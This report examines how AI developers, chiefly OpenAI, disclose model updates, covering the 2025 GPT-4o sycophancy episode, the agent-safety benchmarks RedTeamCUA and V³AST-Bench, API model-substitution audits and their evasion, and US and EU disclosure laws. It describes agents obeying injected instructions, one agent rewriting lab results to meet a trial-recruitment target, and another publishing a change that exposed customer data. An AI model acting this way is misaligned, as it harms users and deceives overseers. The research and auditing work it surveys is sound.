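The second post describes how OpenAI trains these updates. OpenAI starts with a base model and trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, scoring the model's answers with several reward signals and training the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

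For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, but it is plausible, since people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

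The updated model did well on most of OpenAI's tests of behavior and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The A/B result was less reassuring than it seemed, because the test partly measured whether people liked the answers, which the new training signal also rewarded.

The safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the tests OpenAI ran before a release tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users in the trial had liked it, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

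A system card would probably have made the update look safe, because OpenAI had no sycophancy score to include. The testers' doubts were the best warning available, and OpenAI could have summarized them in one sentence of the release notes.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI admitted in its May 2 post that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that the release notes had too little information. Under this report's definitions, the update still counts as announced, though poorly described.

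In a post, OpenAI promised to communicate about model updates in ChatGPT "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain the known limitations of incremental updates as it did for major launches. Later in the post, it committed only to "try to communicate" subtle changes that could meaningfully affect how people use ChatGPT. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch.

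OpenAI wrote that it describes its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches", which leaves smaller updates to the release notes. It did not promise to publish safety results for every update.

### Whether OpenAI kept the promise

At first, OpenAI documented its changes well. The May 12 entry in its *Model Release Notes*, a list separate from the general ChatGPT notes, describes a small change to GPT-4o's instructions that helped the model call the image generator when it should. On June 7, OpenAI warned that an upgrade to ChatGPT's voice mode could cause odd variations in pitch and, rarely, sounds resembling ads or background music. On June 13, it listed known limitations of an upgrade to search, including longer answers.

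Those warnings were specific and useful, but OpenAI soon stopped including them. The table lists nine later updates to ChatGPT's main chat models that did not come with a new name. None of the updates' release notes has a section on known limitations.

| Date | Model | Main change | Safety results |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 15, 2025 | GPT-5 | Warmer personality | A statement that sycophancy had not increased, without figures |
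| October 3, 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | Better responses to people in distress | Published 24 days later |
| January 22, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational | None in the note |
| February 10, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured tone, clearer advice | None in the note |
| March 16, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers at the end of answers | None in the note |
| May 28, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Easier to read | None in the note |
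| June 24, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Better at advice, planning and shopping | None in the note |
| August 6, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | More reliable facts, more focused answers | Published the same day |
| October 29, 2026 | GPT-6, mainly for free and Go users | More concise, less flattering | None in the note |

Many of these updates were small. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the February version of GPT-5.2 Instant: "Not a huge change, but hopefully you find it a little better." A full system card would be excessive for a change such as using fewer bullet points. But OpenAI had also expected the April 2025 update to be subtle, so its estimate of a change's size is weak evidence that the change is safe.

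A sycophancy score would have been most useful for the update of June 24, 2026. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 Instant would be better at helping people who were making decisions or asking for advice, and would adapt more when they "push back on an answer". Adapting more could mean that the model corrects its mistakes more readily, or that it gives in when the user is wrong. A sycophancy test could have distinguished the two, and OpenAI had promised to make such tests part of its release process. It may well have run one, but the release note doesn't report a result.

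GPT-5.5 Instant has a system card, in which OpenAI uses GPT-5.3 Instant as the main comparison. OpenAI updated the model twice within two months of its launch, but in the release note for each update it neither mentions the card nor explains whether the card's results still apply.

The August 2026 update was much better documented. Besides the safety card, OpenAI published results from an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions. Answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common with the new GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna, the new default for free users. These figures don't show how much the August version of Sol improved on the July version.

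OpenAI did not always announce changes when it made them. On June 6, 2025, five weeks after promising to announce subtle updates, it said it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini that it had deployed less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers. Its automated monitoring had found an increase in content flags. Neither list of release notes has an earlier entry for that version, so users apparently learned of it only when OpenAI removed it.

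### The unannounced cut in reasoning time

In September 2025, OpenAI began letting paying users choose how long its Thinking model reasoned before answering. Standard became the default, while Extended kept the longer time that Plus users had been getting. Pro users also had a shorter setting, Light, and a longer one, Heavy.

On February 4, 2026, OpenAI published a note about three changes to these settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking:

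- On January 10, it had shortened Standard and Light because users preferred faster answers. It had also shortened Extended by mistake.
- On February 3, it had made another small cut to Standard.
- On February 4, it was restoring Extended to its earlier level.

People who had chosen more reasoning therefore got less of it for 25 days. Neither list has an entry dated January 10. The nearest entries in the ChatGPT notes are about health records (January 7) and dictation (January 12).

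This doesn't quite prove that OpenAI disclosed nothing earlier. No archived copy of the notes seems to exist from between January 10 and February 4, and OpenAI could have mentioned the change elsewhere. An entry's date also doesn't prove when OpenAI posted it. For example, the newest copy of the ChatGPT release notes has an entry dated October 20, 2026, about copying websites made with ChatGPT, but a copy from the end of October does not include it.

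The deliberate cuts to Standard and Light on January 10 were probably a silent change. The cut to Extended was different because it was a mistake, and OpenAI could not have announced it before noticing it. Announcing the deliberate cuts might still have helped users spot the mistake sooner. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort two months later, it told users in the product.

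Some users suspected a reduction before or around the time of OpenAI's note. In *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex are now 40% faster*, a Hacker News thread started by davidbarker, one commenter recalled ChatGPT getting worse a week or two after GPT-5.2's release. That would have been December, before the January cut, so the recollection is poor evidence for this change. A commenter speaking for OpenAI replied that the company kept the behavior of its API models constant and that outsiders could easily detect any change. Another objected that the complaint was about ChatGPT, which this assurance did not cover, and linked to a post on X as evidence of the reduction.

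There is no evidence that the shorter reasoning made ChatGPT less safe. But OpenAI had used reasoning as a safeguard. Until October 2025, it sent conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, and it stopped only when GPT-5 Instant handled those conversations as well as the reasoning models did. A safety score measured with long reasoning may not hold when the model reasons for less time.

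OpenAI also wrote in February that it periodically adjusted default thinking times and would continue to do so. The ChatGPT notes for the rest of the year have no similar entry, so OpenAI either made no more such adjustments or did not report them there.

### What release notes record and what they leave out

The release notes are a good record of when a change happened, which product it affected and who received it. A newer OpenAI page also labels each entry with its product and release stage. The notes sometimes cover models that users cannot select. For example, on July 6, 2026, OpenAI replaced the fallback model that people get after reaching their limit for GPT-5.5 Instant. The fallback does not appear in the model menu, so few users would have known about the change without the note.

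The release notes rarely identify a checkpoint. Versions were easier to identify in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when OpenAI told users to look for "ChatGPT Dec 15 Version" at the bottom of the screen. Users can now ask ChatGPT which model is active, but the name GPT-5.2 Instant, for example, covered at least three versions in two months. Developers could also be using a model that changed under the same name, because OpenAI offered the February 2026 update in the API as "gpt-5.2-chat-latest".

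OpenAI also seldom uses the notes to explain which safety tests it reran or which safeguards changed. In October 2026, it let GPT-6 Pro run several agents in parallel and improved the model's use of tools. In the release note, OpenAI explains how users can follow the agents' progress but not whether it tested the parallel agents for prompt injection or unwanted actions.

OpenAI can tell readers where to find the relevant safety information in one sentence, as it did when it released o3-pro in June 2025. It explained that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 and that the safety details were in the o3 card. A month earlier, its note on GPT-4.1 had directed readers to its page of continuing test results. A similar sentence in the notes for GPT-5.5 Instant could have told users whether the May 2026 card still applied.

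Readers have to check both the ChatGPT release notes and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The ChatGPT notes omit the o4-mini withdrawal, and the model notes omit the warmer GPT-5 personality of August 2025. An August 2026 copy of the model notes also has no entry for that month's GPT-5.6 update, even though that update is one of the best documented.

The October 2026 update to make GPT-6 less flattering is missing from the ChatGPT notes too. It appears in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the model notes. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the existing main model and got the update only in the fallback model. OpenAI gave no measurement of how flattering GPT-6 had been, which is disappointing after what happened with GPT-4o.

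### Old conversations move to new models

When OpenAI retires a model from ChatGPT, it usually moves existing conversations to a successor. In March 2026, it moved GPT-5.1 conversations to GPT-5.3 Instant or the matching GPT-5.4 model, and in June it moved GPT-5.2 conversations to GPT-5.5. According to Releasebot, OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October. A user who began a conversation with GPT-5.2 in January could therefore have been continuing it with a third model by the end of the year.

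The March and June release notes name the successor models, so these are announced changes, but the October note does not name one. It is also hard to reconstruct what happened when GPT-4o left ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says old conversations default to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 models. GPT-5.3 Instant did not come out until March 3, so OpenAI must have revised the page, and the page does not name the model that took over in February.

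A new model may have a good system card, but it also continues a conversation that another model helped write. If the old model had spent weeks agreeing with a user's bad idea, its replies could influence the new one. Tests on fresh conversations would not show how well the new model recovers from that influence.

Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people build with their own instructions. When OpenAI retired a model, it automatically moved the custom GPTs that used it to the closest successor, so any checks their builders had made applied to the old model. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would eventually retire custom GPTs and let people convert them to plugins. This time, it advised builders to test the converted versions.

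## Measuring what changes when a model is replaced

An outdated system card does little harm if the new model behaves like the old one. In several experiments, however, results on the same tests often changed a lot from one model to the next, sometimes for the worse. Outsiders can detect some undisclosed changes with statistical tests, but these tests work much better on a plain API than on an agent.

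### An early comparison of two GPT-4 versions

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered both versions of each model through its API, so they could be asked the same questions.

The June version of GPT-4 was more cautious than the March version, directly answering 5% of 100 sensitive questions, down from 21%. With a popular jailbreak added, the rate fell from 78% to 31%. GPT-3.5 became slightly less cautious over the same period, with its rate rising from 2% to 8% without the jailbreak.

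The paper became famous for a different result, which seemed to show GPT-4 getting worse at math and programming. The share of its programming answers that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10% because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test counted those answers as failures. When the researchers removed the extra text, the June version's success rate was 70%, up from 52% for the earlier version.

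The blog post *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* criticized the first version of the paper for measuring the code's formatting instead of its correctness. It also pointed out that the math test asked whether numbers were prime but used only primes. Neither version of GPT-4 was really checking. When the bloggers tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite".

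Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers and still found a drop from 84% to 51%. They drew these numbers at random, so many were presumably even or divisible by five, whereas the bloggers had excluded numbers with small factors. The March version may therefore have been better only at the easy cases.

The post's main point was that a model's behavior can change while its abilities stay the same. Such a change still matters for agents, because the surrounding software needs answers in a certain form. Chen and colleagues also tested an agent that searched Wikipedia. It answered 1.2% of questions exactly right with the March version of GPT-4 and 37.8% with the June version. One cause was that the software couldn't read some of the March version's replies, even when they were correct.

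### New models in the same test environment

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) connects a virtual desktop computer to copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. The attacker can only post text where an ordinary user could. For example, a forum comment might tell the agent to delete a system file before installing the software its user wants, and a script then checks whether the file is gone. The earlier benchmark OS-Harm uses a language model as the judge. Liao and colleagues avoided relying on one because a prompt injection could mislead it too.

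The full benchmark has 864 cases, which combine 9 user tasks with 24 attack goals and 4 ways of wording them. Each agent starts on the page with the injection and gets three runs per case. An attack counts as successful if it works in any of the three. Attacks succeeded in 42.9% of cases against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Anthropic's computer-use tools and in 7.6% against Operator.

Liao and colleagues then took 50 of the most effective attacks and made the agents do the whole task from the beginning. This smaller test includes several newer models:

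| Agent | Successful attacks | Agent never reached the injection | Agent recognized the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 of 50 (50%) | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 of 50 (48%) | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 of 46 (83%) | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 0 | 25 |
| Operator, with a user who approves everything | 21 of 50 (42%) | 11 | 0 |
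| Operator, with its checks working | 5 of 50 (10%) | 4 | 0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same score for different reasons. The older model often got lost before it reached the attack, while the newer one always reached it and recognized it half the time. Opus 4.5 was capable enough to find the page and carry out the attacker's instructions, but it rarely noticed anything wrong. So a low attack success rate in an old system card may partly reflect the model's failure to reach the attack, and a more capable replacement can lose that accidental protection.

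The two Operator rows show how much the product's safeguards contribute. With the safeguards working, a safety check stopped 30 of the 50 attacks and a request for permission stopped 3 more.

Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *V³AST-Bench*, found a similar mix of large and small changes in coding agents. Their benchmark has 212 risky tasks, such as installing software that secretly steals passwords. Each is paired with a harmless task that requires similar work. A risky task counts toward an agent's score only if the agent completes the harmless one in all four attempts, so an agent can't look safe merely because it is incompetent. An agent fails a risky task if even one of its four runs is harmful.

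In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 caused harm in 52.8% of the eligible tasks and Opus 4.8 in 20.9%. Each completed 92.0% of the twins. In Codex, the rate fell only from 70.4% with GPT-5.5 to 63.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and each completed 97.2% of the twins. This seven-point gap on about 206 tasks could be due to chance, but GPT-5.6 Sol also did better in the three other harnesses where the researchers tested both models.

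For some models, the harness greatly affected how often they caused harm. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, caused harm in 28.4% of tasks in a minimal harness and 77.0% in Codex. Feng and colleagues suspect that instructions to keep working until the task is finished can make a model less cautious. In one Codex run, the model Kimi-K3 realized that a requested change would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but decided that its instructions didn't allow it to stop and ask. It then published the change.

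These rates are probably higher than they would be in normal use, because the researchers turned off permission requests in both products and also turned off Codex's built-in sandbox. It is also hard to tell which part of a harness causes a difference. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which compares six models answering directly and through three kinds of harness, cautions that its results apply to each harness as a whole, including its prompts.

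### Newer models are not always safer

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests what agents do when following the rules would mean missing a target. In one scenario, the agent has to recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 are eligible. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25 so they would qualify.

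The benchmark has 40 scenarios, each with two wordings, so every model gets 80 runs in the same software. A panel of AI models judges the results. The current version of the paper compares nine older models with their successors. The rate of serious violations rose in four pairs and fell in five, but most of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. The two clear changes were both increases, from 40.0% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5.

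OpenAI's own test of destructive actions in Codex shows steady improvement over roughly the same period. Both results can be right, because a model may become more careful with a user's files and also more willing to falsify data to meet a target.

Results from different tests are even harder to combine. Claude Opus 4.5 had the worst score in the end-to-end RedTeamCUA test, but it was the most resistant of 13 models in a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios. They succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model.

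The two results for Opus 4.5 don't contradict each other. The competition counted every failed attempt, and most of its attacks also had to stay hidden from the user, whereas RedTeamCUA used 50 attacks that had already worked well on other agents.

Some weaknesses carry over from one model to the next, so old attacks are worth rerunning. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition with 22 models, which produced attacks that also worked on two models that were not included. Gray Swan, which runs the competitions, has held further rounds of the newer competition, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

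### How many trials a comparison needs

OpenAI's figures for Operator, 23% successful injections with GPT-4o and 20% with o3, show how hard it is to measure a small change. Suppose these are the true rates. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The standard formula for the number of independent trials per version is:

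n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.23 × 0.77 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.23 − 0.20)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket adds up the random variation in the two versions' results, and the last bracket is the difference to detect. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.3371 ÷ 0.0009, or about 2,940 trials for each version. OpenAI's test had 31 scenarios, so it was about 95 times too small to detect that difference.

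The same formula shows roughly how far the rate would have to fall from 23% for tests of other sizes to detect the change:

| Trials per version | A test of this size | Detectable fall from 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Operator's injection test | To about 1% |
| 50 | RedTeamCUA, end to end | To about 4% |
| 212 | V³AST-Bench | To about 13% |
| 1,166 | Deep research's injection test | To about 18% |
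| 2,940 | None of these | To 20% |

With 31 scenarios, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points, so OpenAI's result is compatible with o3 being either much better or much worse than GPT-4o at resisting injections.

A tester can use fewer attacks by giving both versions the same ones and comparing the results attack by attack. In the best case, where o3 resists every attack GPT-4o resists and a few more, about 260 attacks would be enough. Running each of the 31 scenarios 95 times would also produce 2,945 results, but they would not be independent. The tester would learn precisely how the versions handle those 31 attacks but little about how they handle others.

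### How to test whether an API serves the expected model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check whether two sets of answers come from the same model. They wanted to audit companies that sell access to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The tester needs only the text of the answers:

1. Choose some prompts. The main experiments used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, which the model had to continue.
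2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model, and the same number from the API, with the same settings.
3. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions where they have the same token (a word or piece of a word). Do this for pairs within each set and for pairs across the two sets.
4. Add the average similarity within the first set to the average within the second, then subtract twice the average across the sets.
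5. Mix all the answers together, divide them at random into two new sets, and repeat the calculation many times. This shows how large the result can get by chance.
6. If the real result is larger than about 95% of the random ones, conclude that the API is serving something different.

Suppose two answers from the same source match in 12 positions on average, but answers from different sources match in only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sources were the same model, all three averages would be about 12 and the result would be close to zero. Statisticians call this measure maximum mean discrepancy.

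In simulations, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. The alterations included quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money, and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test could also detect a small amount of extra training on code, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints (places where a company serves one particular model) from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint was supposed to serve one of four Llama models from Meta. The researchers accepted two common levels of precision and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from the model's answers at both levels. They flagged 11 endpoints, including all of Perplexity's. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

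A flag doesn't necessarily mean that an endpoint is worse or that the company is dishonest, since the company may have quantized the model or made a mistake in the software that picks each word. But some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI passed every test. Liang co-founded that company and disclosed the connection in the paper.

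### What can defeat the test

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied how a dishonest company could substitute a cheaper model without being detected. The easiest way is to use the cheaper model only some of the time. When 20% of the answers came from a quantized version, the detection test did no better than chance.

Other simple methods also failed. Classifiers that try to recognize a model's writing style were right about 50% of the time when comparing original and quantized models, no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is doesn't work well, because a hidden instruction can make it give another name. Benchmark scores hardly differed between original and quantized models, and a company could also recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

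Log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each possible token, are more informative, but in March 2025 OpenAI's API gave them for only the top 20 tokens and Anthropic's gave none. Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware that can prove which model is running. In their test, the hardware reduced total output by less than 3% when the server was busy, but this approach works only if the company running the model agrees to use it.

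Newer methods address some of these problems. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares each answer from the API with many answers from a trusted copy of the model. If both are the same model, the API's answer should be equally likely to rank anywhere among the trusted copy's answers. The questions resemble ordinary use, so the company providing the API can't easily identify them as a test.

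*API-TAIL* (2026), a method from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model. It first adjusts for differences that affect all the answers, such as a hidden system prompt or a different randomness setting, because honest companies make those changes too. In tests on 26 endpoints that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, the method detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

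With ordinary user settings, *API-TAIL* never detected a 10% substitution by the previous version of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. It detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. An older version from the same family is much harder to detect than a rival company's model.

These methods need a trusted copy of the advertised model, which outsiders don't have for GPT-6 or Claude. Outsiders can only compare a closed model's current answers with its earlier ones. Gao and colleagues' test allows this, but only if someone saved answers from before the change.

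*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that continuous monitoring can be cheap. The researchers checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, requesting the log probability of a single token each time. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the endpoints. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, although Nebius AI said it made changes regularly.

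*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need log probabilities. It finds prompts for which two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, so even a tiny change to the model can change which one it usually produces. Both monitoring methods can detect a change, but a tester would still need to find out whether the model had become less safe.

### Why agents are harder to test

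An agent such as ChatGPT agent has no reliable baseline because the websites it visits change from day to day. The same request can lead to different pages and actions even if the model hasn't changed. Liao and colleagues avoided this problem by using their own copies of websites, but a consumer agent works on the live internet.

The product also adds hidden instructions, and possibly the user's saved memories, to every request. A change in either can look like a change of model. Consumer products don't normally show log probabilities, so the cheapest kind of monitoring, which relies on them, isn't possible.

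Routing makes the problem worse because some products, such as deep research, send requests to different models depending on the user's plan, settings or remaining allowance. To an outside tester, the result looks much like the partial substitution that the earlier tests failed to detect. Two testers may also get different versions when a company tries out an update on a small group of users.

Usage limits are a more basic obstacle. The Plus plan limited ChatGPT agent to 40 messages a month, so collecting 250 answers, as in Gao and colleagues' main test, would have taken more than six months. Even with the Pro plan's limit of 400, running 2,940 trials on just one version would have taken more than seven months, and OpenAI could have replaced the model again by then.

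Large changes are easier to notice because agents leave clues, such as how long they work and how many pages they open. A sudden drop in working time alerted SecureBio to a change during its tests of ChatGPT agent.

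## What laws and company policies require after a change

Outsiders can rarely detect a small change in an agent, so they mostly depend on the developer to report it. California, New York and the European Union have laws that require safety documents for the most powerful AI models, and all of them cover some changes after release. But they require documents about models, not products, so a developer that moves an existing product to a model with its own system card probably doesn't have to publish anything new.

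| Rule | What calls for a document | Deadline | Who receives it | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version | By the time of deployment | Anyone, on the developer's website | Yes, possibly with redactions |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 1, 2027 | The same | The same | The same | Yes |
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | A relevant change to the model | None fixed, but the documentation must stay current | The European AI Office on request, and in part companies that build on the model | Not necessarily |
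| EU Code of Practice, Model Report | A change that undermines the developer's reasons for accepting the risk | Before release, if the developer changes the model deliberately | The European AI Office | A summary, in some cases |

### California lets developers define a substantial change

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, so it did not apply to the releases of Operator, ChatGPT agent or the retrained Atlas agent. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, defined as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

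California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (full text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card with this information counts as a transparency report.

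SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in a published safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. A large developer that breaks its own framework or fails to publish a required report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can bring the case.

A reasonable argument for this approach is that a fixed rule, such as a minimum amount of extra training, would miss a short round of training that weakened a model's refusals. The developer also knows best what it changed. The drawback is that the developer can set the threshold high enough to exclude most of its updates.

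California may not clarify "substantially modified" soon. In December 2025, *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) urged the state to settle several unclear terms before companies and courts had to guess. Its main example from SB 53 was "frontier model", and it did not discuss "substantially modified". Curl also wrote that the Department of Technology could update the definition of "frontier model" itself, but the law only allows the department to make recommendations to the Legislature. Those recommendations start by January 2027 and cover "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

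Curl also points out that a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. The small model may be nearly as capable but need far less computing power, which could put it below the threshold. A product could then switch to that model without a transparency report, even if the change would have counted as substantial for a larger model.

The required risk summaries are also narrower than a typical system card. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain serious crimes committed by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. An agent that emails a user's resignation letter because of a prompt injection falls far below this threshold. The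 law therefore mostly does not cover confirmation rates, ordinary privacy tests or sycophancy scores, although these are among the results most likely to change when a developer replaces an agent's model.

SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to correct or label an old report when it publishes a new one. Frameworks are the only documents developers must revise on a schedule. Large developers must review theirs every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

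Earlier in 2025, Anthropic had proposed a federal rule that would come a little closer to solving this. It would require developers to publish system cards at deployment and update them "if models are substantially modified". An updated card would help readers who find the old page first, but this proposal also leaves "substantially modified" undefined.

### An early dispute over a company's own wording

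*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating SB 53. The group said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. Under the framework, a model rated "High" for cybersecurity needed special protection against deception and sabotage by the model itself. OpenAI said this requirement applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

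OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. That seems right, because a developer shouldn't first interpret its own rule in the same document where it claims to have complied.

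The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. The dispute was about safeguards rather than updates, but a similar one could easily arise over the phrase "substantially modified". A developer with vague criteria could decide after an update that the change was too small to need a report, and outsiders would have little basis for objecting.

### New York copied the rule but can add to it

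New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original did not require a transparency report, but the amended law requires one that mirrors California's, with the same trigger and deadline, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

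New York's amended RAISE Act has the same definition problem. It requires large developers' frameworks to cover how they decide when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

New York's RAISE Act puts an office within the Department of Financial Services in charge of implementation. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, this office can adopt rules, which could give examples of updates that always need a report. SB 53 doesn't give any California agency a similar general power.

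The RAISE Act doesn't cover many agent products. Companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A startup that switches its browsing agent from Claude to GPT-6 therefore doesn't have to report the change under the Act. This is reasonable for catastrophic risk, because the models' developers have to assess that themselves. But the Act doesn't require anyone to test whether the startup's confirmation prompts and other safeguards still work after the switch.

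### The European Union requires updates, mostly out of public view

The EU AI Act imposes the most explicit duty to keep documents current. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must keep their technical documentation up to date, including evaluation results, and give it to the European AI Office on request. They must also keep information up to date for companies that build on the model.

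The Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. Developers that sign its transparency chapter agree to revise the documentation when relevant details change, including when they update the same model, and to keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. A regulator could therefore work out which model version was in service at a given time, which is often impossible from OpenAI's release notes. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing this documentation but doesn't require it.

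Developers of the most powerful models have further duties. According to Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, these apply to developers that have used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. California's threshold is ten times as high. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies. The European Commission warns in its guidelines that developers in Meta's position may face more requests for information, including about changes to a model throughout its life.

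Signatories to the Code write a Model Report on each covered model and send it to the AI Office. They must update the report if they have reason to think that their justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include further training, access to new tools, and a material change in how AI systems use the model. If a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model.

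This trigger is better than California's in one important respect, which is that a developer has to consider tools and products as well as training. This matters for systems like ChatGPT agent, whose biological capabilities seem to have increased mainly through better searching.

But "materially" is almost as vague as "substantially", and the public may never see the result, because signatories only have to publish summaries of their Model Reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks. Kodama and Chen note that developers are also exempt from hiring outside evaluators for models that count as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one they have already assessed.

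Signatories have been expected to follow the Code since August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until August 2026. For the first year, a developer that failed to update a Model Report faced little immediate legal risk.

### What the companies' policies add

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the new laws. The document serves as OpenAI's safety framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of its framework for the EU. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

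For models covered by the EU rules, OpenAI promises to update the Model Report if the basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Its three examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, uses or integrations that "materially increase risk", and a serious incident. The second is slightly narrower than the Code's example, which covers a material change in use or integration even if the developer has not concluded that risk increased.

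OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the report for each of its most capable models. It won't do so if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. OpenAI has been releasing models so quickly that the exception for upcoming releases could apply often.

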